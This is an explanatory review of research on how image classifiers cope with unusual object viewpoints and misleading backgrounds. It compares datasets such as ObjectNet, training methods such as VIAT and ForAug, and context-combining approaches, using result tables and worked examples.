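Borji (2020) argued in *ObjectNet Dataset* that some of the drop came from asking for one label in a scene with several objects. He drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 pictures from the shared categories and tested six networks on the cropped pictures. Accuracy was about 20 to 30 points higher than on whole pictures when he ran both tests with his own code, but only 10 to 15 points higher than the whole-picture scores that Barbu and colleagues had published. The larger figure is the fairer estimate of the effect of cropping because both scores come from the same code. Borji's whole-picture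 scores were lower than the published ones, possibly because he did not average predictions over altered copies of each picture.

Cropping did not close the gap with ImageNet. Borji calculated that adding 30 points to the best published results would still leave a gap of at least 15 points.

In Borji (2021), *Contemplating real-world object classification*, cropping raised accuracy on bananas from 26.88 to 70.3 per cent. This gain does not measure how much the networks rely on the background, because cropping also enlarges the object, as with the camera-trap pictures, and here it removes other objects that the networks might have named.

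Some ObjectNet pictures are hard for people too, and Borji found a few with wrong labels. Barbu and colleagues found human performance of around 95 per cent in a pilot study, but according to Borji the participants named the objects in a scene rather than choosing one label for a cropped object.

The original drop on ObjectNet was measured on networks from 2019 or earlier. *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* (Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues, 2022) reports that CLIP significantly outperformed earlier models on ObjectNet.

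### Five factors changed one at a time

Ibrahim and colleagues used renders to compare the effects of pose, background, size, position and lighting colour. They placed 50 3D models from each of 54 categories on natural photographs of sky, water, cities, homes and grass. They trained 11 pretrained networks on objects in one standard setting and tested them on new objects with one factor changed. They trained only a new final layer in one version and fine-tuned the whole network in the other. The table gives averages over the networks.

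| | Final layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the standard setting | 72.26% | 82.71% |
| Loss from a new pose | 42.03 points | 49.99 points |
| Loss from a new background | 26.17 points | 22.09 points |
| Loss from a new size | 22.69 points | 20.20 points |
| Loss from a new position | 5.79 points | 6.36 points |
| Loss from a new lighting colour | 2.08 points | 3.22 points |

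Pose caused the largest loss in every network, but the ranking of factors depends on how far each one varied. A wider range of positions, for example, would probably have caused a larger loss.

The background loss means something different from the gap in ImageNet-9. All 54 categories had the same standard background during this training, so the background could not help the networks tell them apart. The loss must come from unfamiliar scenery or from associations the networks had learned in earlier training.

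Networks also differed much more in their sensitivity to background than in their sensitivity to pose. After fine-tuning, a vision transformer pretrained on 14 million pictures lost only 9.83 points on new backgrounds but 46.95 on new poses. MAE, which learns by reconstructing missing parts of pictures, lost 44.73 points on new backgrounds and 50.50 on new poses.

The researchers also tested whether varying one factor during training helps with another. They increased the share of training objects shown with variation and measured how fast the losses shrank. When they trained only the final layer, varying the pose reduced the background loss 93 per cent as fast as varying the background did, but varying the background reduced the pose loss only 57 per cent as fast as varying the pose did.

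These rates make the benefit look larger than it is. When only 5 per cent of the objects varied, the networks did far worse than when none varied. The loss from a new position, for example, grew from about 5 points to nearly 40. Part of the later improvement therefore only reversed this decline. When half the objects varied in one factor, the average effect on the other factors was only 1 to 3 per cent.

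### Backgrounds and zoom in 3DB

Leclerc and colleagues used their 3DB program to vary pose, size and background together for 16 objects. Averaged over objects, their ResNet-18 was one-fifth as accurate on a grey pier as in a factory yard. The background affected its accuracy much more for lemons and oranges than for a tennis ball. Orientation mattered less for symmetrical objects, such as balls, than for a drill. The background photographs also lit the objects, so changing the background changed their shading too.

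They then rendered a coffee mug in all 408 available scenes. Accuracy was highest against skies, fields and mountains and lowest in indoor and city scenes, although mugs should have been easiest to recognise indoors if the network mainly used the background as a clue to the object. Scenes with more edges tended to have lower accuracy, which suggests that clutter reduced accuracy more than a suitable setting improved it. This fits the idea that the strongest networks in Abbas and Deny's tests did better on grey because it removed distracting detail. However, ResNet-18 seldom recognised the mug even on white.

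One 3DB result directly shows an interaction between zoom and background. The network recognised an orange at double zoom with high accuracy in most scenes, but failed at the same zoom in a well-lit mountain scene. Separate averages for zoom and scene would have hidden this failure. Leclerc and colleagues averaged these results over random poses, so they do not show whether the mountain scene reduced accuracy more in some poses than in others.

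### What remains inferred

Researchers have directly measured three interactions: turning an object and its background in-plane, rotating and shrinking an object on a grey background, and changing the zoom and scene for an orange. The combined effect of an unusual out-of-plane pose and an unrelated scene is still largely inferred. Agarwal and colleagues' COVAR test comes close to measuring it, since CLIP's accuracy on new backgrounds halved when the viewpoint also changed. But measuring the interaction also requires CLIP's accuracy on the original backgrounds, with and without the new viewpoint, from pictures edited in the same way.

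Ibrahim and colleagues' fine-tuned networks averaged 82.7 per cent in the standard setting, 32.7 per cent in new poses and 60.6 per cent on new backgrounds. The accuracy these averages predict for both changes together depends heavily on how the two effects are assumed to combine.

| Assumption | Predicted accuracy with both changes |
|---|---|
| The two losses add up | 10.6% |
| The two accuracies multiply | 19.8% |
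| They multiply, with ordinary errors counted once | 24.0% |

Accuracy below 10.6 per cent would mean that networks fail under the combined change on some objects they recognise under either change alone. Accuracy well above 24 per cent would suggest that networks tend to fail on the same objects under each change, or that the changes partly cancel out. Ibrahim and colleagues rendered 3.1 million pictures with two factors changed, which would allow this test, but their tables give the losses for one factor at a time.

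## Training and design that reduce the two sensitivities

Most methods for making classifiers more robust target either viewpoint or background. They tend to bring large gains on the kind of image they were designed for and much smaller gains on other photographs.

### Why rotating the training pictures is not enough

Rotating a training photograph turns the object only within the image plane, so it reveals no new surfaces. If every photograph of a bus shows its front or side, rotated copies still don't show its roof or underside. Mirroring helps slightly more, because a mirrored picture of a bus's left side resembles its right side.

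Tilted pictures might still teach a network something useful about unseen sides, but they did not help Siddiqui and colleagues' networks with pitch.

The missing views therefore have to come from other photographs or from 3D models. In Alcorn and colleagues' study, retraining on 30 rendered objects hardly helped with new objects, but Abbas and Deny's comparison suggests that much larger photograph collections do help. More closely spaced views of each object may also help. In *InfiNoVA* (2026), a study of robots that handle objects, a controller trained with one camera succeeded 76 per cent of the time from that camera's position and 6 per cent from random positions. Training with five cameras raised the success rate at random positions to 24 per cent, and adding many synthesised views raised it to 40 per cent. A robot also has to judge where things are, so it is hard to infer from these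 figures how much a classifier would gain.

### Training on the views that fail

Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, turned the search for failing viewpoints into a training method, VIAT. ViewFool had learned a distribution of views that fool a fixed classifier. VIAT alternates between learning such distributions and correcting the classifier:

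$$\min_W \sum_i \max_{p_i} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{v \sim p_i}\big[L(f_W(R_i(v)), y_i)\big] + \lambda H(p_i) \Big) .$$

The inner maximisation uses ViewFool's objective to find the worst viewpoints for each object $i$, and the outer minimisation adjusts the classifier's weights $W$ to lower the loss on those viewpoints. The two have to alternate because the worst viewpoints change as the classifier learns. For example, once it recognises a sofa from behind, its worst viewpoint may be from above.

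The training set has 900 synthetic objects, nine from each of 100 ImageNet classes. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Fit a fast NeRF to pictures of each object, so that a program can render new views.
2. Run GMVFool, the search that learns a mixture of Gaussians, for 50 steps on every object.
3. In each later round, update the distribution for one random object per class, with ten steps of search.
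4. Draw viewpoints from the distributions, render them and train the classifier on these pictures together with ImageNet photographs, in a ratio of 1 to 32.

In step 4, the program often draws an object's viewpoints from the distribution of another object in the same class. Ruan and colleagues had noticed that classifiers misclassify similar objects, such as four different sofas, from similar directions. Sharing the distributions gives the classifier more varied views and makes it less likely to memorise a few of them.

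The test used 100 new objects, one per class. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet photographs of these classes and on the views that GMVFool found of the new objects.

| Training | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, failing views | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, failing views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 85.60% | 8.98% | 92.88% | 29.10% |
| With renders from common views | 85.76% | 19.30% | 92.78% | 46.48% |
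| With renders from random views | 85.82% | 33.52% | 92.78% | 67.34% |
| VIAT | 85.70% | 59.61% | 92.56% | 83.13% |

VIAT raised accuracy on failing views by more than 50 points and changed ordinary accuracy by at most 0.32 points. Random views account for about 70 per cent of the total gain for the transformer and about half for ResNet-50, although Ruan and colleagues conclude that such views have great limitations. Searching for failing views is therefore worthwhile, but showing the network more sides of more objects also helps a great deal.

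On ImageNet-V+, the VIAT-trained transformer scored 75.49 per cent, while the best of 40 ordinary networks scored 29.37 per cent. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of VIAT. ImageNet-V+ shows 1,000 synthetic objects in 100 classes, the same numbers as in VIAT's own collection. If they are the same objects, the transformer had trained on nine-tenths of them. It had also learned only those 100 classes, while networks with ordinary ImageNet training usually choose among 1,000.

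The gains for ResNet-50 shrink on other test sets. The middle column below gives results for training with random renders.

| Test set | Photographs only | Random renders | VIAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V (failing views) | 28.15% | 32.83% | 38.96% |
| MIRO (objects seen from all round) | 57.41% | 58.78% | 65.86% |
| ObjectNet | 35.92% | 36.02% | 37.39% |
| CO3D | 64.68% | 64.90% | 66.04% |
| OOWL (objects from several angles) | 51.41% | 51.24% | 52.13% |

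One reason may be that ordinary photographs seldom show an object from its worst angle, which leaves less for VIAT to correct. Another may be that what classifiers learn from renders transfers poorly to photographs. Photographs of real objects taken from the viewpoints that cause errors would help distinguish these explanations. The images used to build each NeRF also came only from the upper hemisphere, so the training could not reliably include views of undersides, and the results provide little evidence about how classifiers handle an overturned bus.

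The main drawback is the computing time. Ruan and colleagues report that ViewFool takes eight hours per object on one graphics processor (GPU) and GMVFool takes three minutes, so searching all 900 objects once takes 7,200 hours with ViewFool and 45 with GMVFool. *Omniview-Tuning* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that the complete training of ResNet-50 on about 1,000 objects still takes around 400 GPU hours.

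### A guarantee for nearby viewpoints

High accuracy on the views that a search has found does not rule out failures that it missed. Ruan and colleagues also developed ViewRS, which gives a guarantee for a range of viewpoints. It renders an object from many viewpoints scattered around a central one and averages the classifier's outputs. Let $p_A$ be the average probability of the leading class, $p_B$ that of the runner-up, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the scatter. If $q(p)$ is the point below which a share $p$ of a standard normal distribution lies, the averaged prediction cannot change within a distance

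$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(q(p_A) - q(p_B)\big)$$

of the central viewpoint. Suppose only yaw varies, with a scatter of 5 degrees, and the averages are 0.9 and 0.1. Then $q$ is 1.28 and −1.28, and the label is safe for turns of up to 6.4 degrees.

The ViewRS guarantee covers the averaged classifier, not a single run of the original one. The averaged classifier may still be consistently wrong within the safe range. Computing the average requires a 3D copy of the object, so ViewRS is useful for comparing classifiers in a laboratory but cannot protect a user who has only one photograph.

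### Omniview-Tuning for vision-language models

CLIP matches pictures with phrases, so training it on new views requires captions as well as pictures. Ruan and colleagues built a set of 4.6 million captioned pictures covering about 94,600 objects. About 24,500 of the objects are 3D models, each rendered from 100 random viewpoints in the upper hemisphere, and most of the others come from videos of real objects. A vision-language model wrote the captions, but it was also sensitive to viewpoint and described a couch as a bed from some angles. The researchers solved this by including the correct category in the prompt.

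Omniview-Tuning pulls CLIP's vectors for different views of one object closer together. It first identifies the outliers, the views whose vectors are unusually far from the rest, and concentrates on those, because pulling every view equally could disrupt what CLIP already does well. It leaves CLIP's original weights unchanged and trains two small additions: a module that transforms the image's vector, and low-rank adapters, which are compact corrections to existing layers.

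| CLIP version | Average change on unusual viewpoints | Average change under other shifts |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | +9.6 points | −2.6 points |
| ViT-B/16 | +10.2 points | −1.4 points |
| ViT-L/14 | +8.9 points | −0.2 points |

The other shifts include sketches, artistic renderings and a newer set of ImageNet-style photographs. The loss was smallest for the largest model, though three models are too few to establish a trend. The viewpoint gains may be somewhat inflated because the training set includes objects from VIAT's collection and the viewpoint tests include ImageNet-V+.

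Neither this method nor VIAT trains a network to ignore the background, so a classifier could learn to recognise a bicycle from every side and still label it "dishwasher" when it appears in a kitchen.

### Pasting objects onto new backgrounds

The usual way to weaken the link between object and scene is to train on images that pair objects with new backgrounds. *ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025) cuts the labelled object out of each ImageNet photograph and fills the hole by inpainting. During training, it pastes the object onto a background from its own class or from any class, at a random position and a varied size. If the original objects were left in the backgrounds, a dog could be pasted beside a visible cat, which would make the label ambiguous.

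A bad cut-out can also leave part of the object behind. The program therefore tries up to three masks per photograph and scores each pair of object and background. Let $P_o$ be the average probability that six classifiers give the right class when they see only the object, $P_b$ the same for the background, and $s$ the ratio of their sizes. The score is

$$\log P_o + \log(1 - P_b) + 2\log\big(1 - |s - 0.1|\big) .$$

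Suppose one mask misses a bicycle's front wheel and has $P_o = 0.8$, $P_b = 0.4$ and $s = 0.2$. Another covers the whole bicycle and has $P_o = 0.9$, $P_b = 0.05$ and $s = 0.25$. Their scores are −0.94 and −0.48, so the program keeps the second mask.

The benefit for ordinary accuracy depends on what else the training includes. For example, MixUp, which blends two training pictures, and CutMix, which splices them, already make the pictures more varied.

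| Network and other changes to the pictures | Without ForAug | With ForAug |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, basic changes | 69.5% | 75.5% |
| ViT-B, strong changes with MixUp and CutMix | 81.9% | 81.9% |
| ViT-L, strong changes with MixUp and CutMix | 79.3% | 82.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 78.3% | 78.8% |

The 3.1-point gain for ViT-L is uncertain because accuracy without ForAug had a standard deviation of 2.3 points over three training runs. Even so, replacing the backgrounds seldom harmed accuracy on ordinary photographs. Nauen and colleagues also report that networks relied less on the background and gained roughly 2 to 19 points on test sets that differ from ImageNet. Because ForAug changes the object's position and size as well as the background, these gains do not measure the effect of new backgrounds alone.

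Preparing ImageNet for ForAug takes just under 30 hours on one multi-GPU machine, about twice as long as training ViT-B once. Anyone can then reuse the cut-outs, and pasting them adds about 1 per cent to the time of each training step. This makes ForAug much easier to apply at scale than VIAT. Like rotated photographs, however, the cut-outs show only the surfaces that the photographer captured.

### Giving more weight to the worst group

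Instead of making new pictures, a researcher can change what the training rewards. Ordinary training lowers the average loss, which a network can do by succeeding on common combinations and failing on rare ones. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) lowers the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_W \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in g}\big[L(f_W(x), y)\big] .$$

Suppose 95 per cent of the waterbirds in a training set are on water and 5 per cent on land. One network has a loss of 0.1 on water and 2.0 on land, which averages 0.195. Another has losses of 0.2 and 0.5, which average 0.215. The first network is better under ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss, but the second is better under group DRO, which minimizes the highest group loss.

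Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that this fails when simply applied to large networks. These networks can fit every training picture almost perfectly, including the waterbirds on land. The worst group's training loss is then close to zero, which leaves little for training to improve, even though the network still fails on new pictures from that group. They therefore limited how closely the network fits the training data, by penalising large weights more than usual or stopping training early. With this addition, worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

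Group DRO needs a group label, such as "waterbird on land", for every training picture. It also can't give more weight to a combination that the training set lacks. This may explain its weak result on Spawrious, a synthetic set in which each dog breed has one kind of background in training and another in testing. Group DRO scored 80.58 per cent and ordinary training scored 77.49 per cent.

### Choosing the words with SAGE

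SAGE, the method Ye and colleagues used to choose one of 80 phrase templates for each picture, needs no training. For each template, it compares the picture with the phrase for every class and subtracts the lowest similarity from the highest. It then uses the template with the largest difference. If one template gives similarities of 0.26 for "waterbird" and 0.27 for "landbird", and another gives 0.30 and 0.24, SAGE uses the second template and answers "waterbird".

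The reasoning is that a misleading background raises the wrong class's similarity towards that of the right class, so a wide gap suggests less interference. But the score does not depend on which class has the higher similarity. For an image of a waterbird, a template with similarities of 0.20 for "waterbird" and 0.31 for "landbird" would be selected for its wide gap and give a confident wrong answer. With many classes, the lowest similarity may belong to an irrelevant class such as "teapot", and then the score is a poor measure of whether the template separates "bicycle" from "unicycle".

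| Method on Waterbirds, mean of five models | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Usual phrase | 84.1% | 36.7% |
| All 80 templates together | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| One random template | 87.8% | 40.1% |
| SAGE | 88.9% | 44.9% |

Using a random template gives 3.4 of the 8.2 points that SAGE gains on the worst group. For CLIP's ResNet-50, using all 80 templates gave 48.4 per cent, while SAGE gave 41.3. With SAGE, all five models stayed below 50 per cent on their worst group, so it reduces the harm from the background but does not make these models reliable.

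### Recognising the object first

In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) classify the object and the whole picture separately, then combine the answers. Zhu and colleagues explored a similar combination earlier with AlexNet, but it relied on hand-drawn boxes or about 100 automatic proposals per picture. The newer method uses OWLv2, a detector that can find objects without knowing which class to look for.

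The detector draws boxes and gives each an objectness score $w$, which is high for a clear, complete object. The classifier labels the contents of every box with some confidence $p$, and the program keeps the box with the largest product $wp$. It then classifies the whole picture, with confidence $p_F$, and uses the object's answer if

$$w p > w_1 p_F ,$$

where $w_1$ is the highest objectness score in the picture. Otherwise, it uses the whole picture's answer.

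Suppose a bicycle stands in a kitchen. The box around it has the highest objectness score, 0.6. The classifier labels the crop inside that box "bicycle" with a confidence of 0.7 and the whole picture "dishwasher" with a confidence of 0.5. The products are 0.42 and 0.30, so the answer is "bicycle". If the bicycle were small and blurred in a street, the classifier might label the crop "tricycle" with a confidence of 0.3 and the whole picture "bicycle" with a confidence of 0.6. The answer would again be "bicycle", this time because the street provided useful context.

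The table gives accuracy for ConvNeXt (a CNN trained on ImageNet) and SigLIP2 (a vision-language model). ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because classifiers got them wrong, and Hard ImageNet has 15 classes closely tied to their backgrounds.

| Test set | ConvNeXt, whole | ConvNeXt, object | ConvNeXt, combined | SigLIP2, whole | SigLIP2, object | SigLIP2, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
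| ImageNet | 82.35% | 82.23% | 83.38% | 82.12% | 77.15% | 82.41% |
| Hard ImageNet | 81.33% | 76.40% | 81.33% | 74.40% | 57.33% | 73.07% |
| CounterAnimal, easy | 87.26% | 89.15% | 89.96% | 91.95% | 90.96% | 92.58% |
| CounterAnimal, hard | 71.62% | 77.64% | 77.69% | 82.42% | 83.02% | 84.31% |
| ImageNet-A | 10.36% | 29.99% | 25.64% | 60.93% | 64.63% | 65.87% |
| ObjectNet | 25.70% | 39.25% | 37.86% | 60.68% | 59.44% | 64.00% |

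The combined answer matched or beat the whole picture in every case except SigLIP2 on Hard ImageNet. For ConvNeXt, however, much of the gain could be achieved without a detector by restoring the centre crop that usually precedes classification, which Janouskova and colleagues had removed. Restoring it raised accuracy to 37.53 per cent on ObjectNet, almost the same as the combined result, and to 76.68 per cent on the hard CounterAnimal set. As with Borji's boxes, enlarging the object may have helped more than removing the scene. The detector made a clear difference on ImageNet-A, where the centre crop reached only 13.77 per cent.

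Unlike VIAT or ForAug, the method requires no retraining, though it has to run the detector once and the classifier several times for each picture. Like Bersch and colleagues' spatial re-ranking, it corrects the answer after the network has run, but it gives the classifier a new, enlarged view of the object.

### The disagreement over context

Janouskova and colleagues argue that the scene is often legitimate evidence, whereas much of the work on backgrounds treats it as a shortcut that a good classifier should avoid. In one of their examples, CLIP labels a tight crop of a car "plug" but labels the whole picture correctly. In another, it recognises an apple in a crop but labels the whole picture "tennis ball".

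Spawrious provides the clearest evidence for the shortcut view. ConvNeXt scored 37.91 per cent on whole pictures after training on the dataset's misleading backgrounds, while a version trained and tested on cropped dogs scored 94.31 per cent. The first figure varied a lot between saved versions of the network, but the direction of the difference is clear. SigLIP2, which had not trained on Spawrious, scored 95.33 per cent on whole pictures. The backgrounds therefore lowered accuracy through the biased training set and had little effect on a model that had not trained on it.

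ForAug's results also support the shortcut view, since networks trained with scrambled backgrounds usually did at least as well on ordinary photographs as networks trained without them. But these networks may have learned to recognise objects better while still using the background when it helped.

The best evidence that backgrounds can help classification comes from FungiTastic, a set of fungus photographs. Cropping to the mushroom lowered ConvNeXt's accuracy from 47.57 to 44.96 per cent, while combining the crop with the whole picture raised it to 48.17. Cropping also removes neighbouring mushrooms, and the detector draws rougher boxes on this set, so the loss of background may not explain the whole drop. But supplying the recorded habitat as separate data raised a larger network's accuracy on crops from 44.00 to 48.22 per cent, and that gain must come from the habitat information.

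Other evidence for context is weaker than it first appears. Janouskova and colleagues cite a study by Taesiri and colleagues in which a classifier trained on backgrounds recognised nearly 75 per cent of the pictures that an object classifier got wrong. Those backgrounds may still have revealed the object's size and proportions, as in Zhu and colleagues' test. On Hard ImageNet, a ConvNeXt fine-tuned on crops scored 72.27 per cent, compared with 81.33 per cent for whole pictures, but its score rose to 80.93 per cent when the detector received the right class name. Most of the gap therefore came from failing to find the right object rather than from losing context, although the class name may also have helped by giving away part of the answer.

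Whether a classifier should use the background depends on whether the link between object and scene will still hold where people use the classifier. A mushroom species grows in a certain habitat for biological reasons, so that link should hold in next year's photographs, but the link between a coyote and one camera's hillside disappears at the next site. Cropping lowered SigLIP2's accuracy by 4.97 points on ImageNet and raised it by 3.70 on ImageNet-A. A user who had to choose between cropping every picture and cropping none would do better with whole pictures if more than about 43 per cent of the photographs resembled ImageNet's and the rest resembled ImageNet-A's.

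Combining the two answers avoids this choice, but the rule relies on the classifier's confidence, and a misleading scene can make a classifier confidently wrong. On Spawrious, ConvNeXt scored 82.95 per cent with the combined answers, 11 points below its score with the crops alone. The risk is probably greatest for small objects, where context is also most useful. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, the background caused a much larger share of CLIP's errors when the object was small.

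### Part-based classifiers

A part-based classifier first identifies parts in an image, then uses them to choose a label. It might look for wheels, handlebars and a frame, and add up the evidence for "bicycle". If a wall hid one wheel, the other parts could still support the right label. A kitchen in the background would add no evidence unless the network mistook something in it for a bicycle part.

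This design alone does not remove either sensitivity. A wheel detector still has to recognise a narrow ellipse when the bicycle turns, and an overturned bus shows axles and an exhaust pipe that few training photographs include. Part detectors can also learn to respond partly to the background, such as the road under a wheel. Janouskova and colleagues include the method from *Mitigating the Effect of Incidental Correlations on Part-based Learning* (Bhatt and colleagues, 2024) among those that direct training towards the object to address this kind of problem.

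None of the experiments above compares a part-based classifier with an ordinary one on rotated objects or new backgrounds, so the expected benefits remain a hypothesis. A useful test would use renders of the same objects from many sides, with the parts labeled. This would show whether an error came from missing a part, such as a wheel, or from how the network combined the parts.

### Tests on both viewpoint and background

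| Method | Viewpoint test | Background test |
|---|---|---|
| VIAT | Failing views and multi-view sets | Only mixed with viewpoint, in ObjectNet |
| Omniview-Tuning | Several viewpoint sets | None that isolates it |
| ForAug | Position and size, but not rotation | Background swaps |
| Group DRO | None | Waterbirds and Spawrious |
| SAGE | None | Waterbirds |
| Localise-then-recognise | Only mixed with background, in ObjectNet | Spawrious, Waterbirds and CounterAnimal |

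ObjectNet is the only test here that varies both viewpoint and background and was used to evaluate two of the methods. VIAT gained 1.5 points on it, and the localise-then-recognise method gained 12.2 with ConvNeXt. Comparing these gains means little because the studies used different classes and networks, and a centre crop accounts for nearly all of the larger gain.

VIAT and ForAug could be combined, because a program can paste a rendered object onto a new background as easily as a cut-out. To see whether the benefits add up, researchers could train one network with views that cause misclassification, one with new backgrounds, one with both and one with neither. They would then need to test each network on the same objects in usual and unusual poses, against fitting and unrelated scenes.
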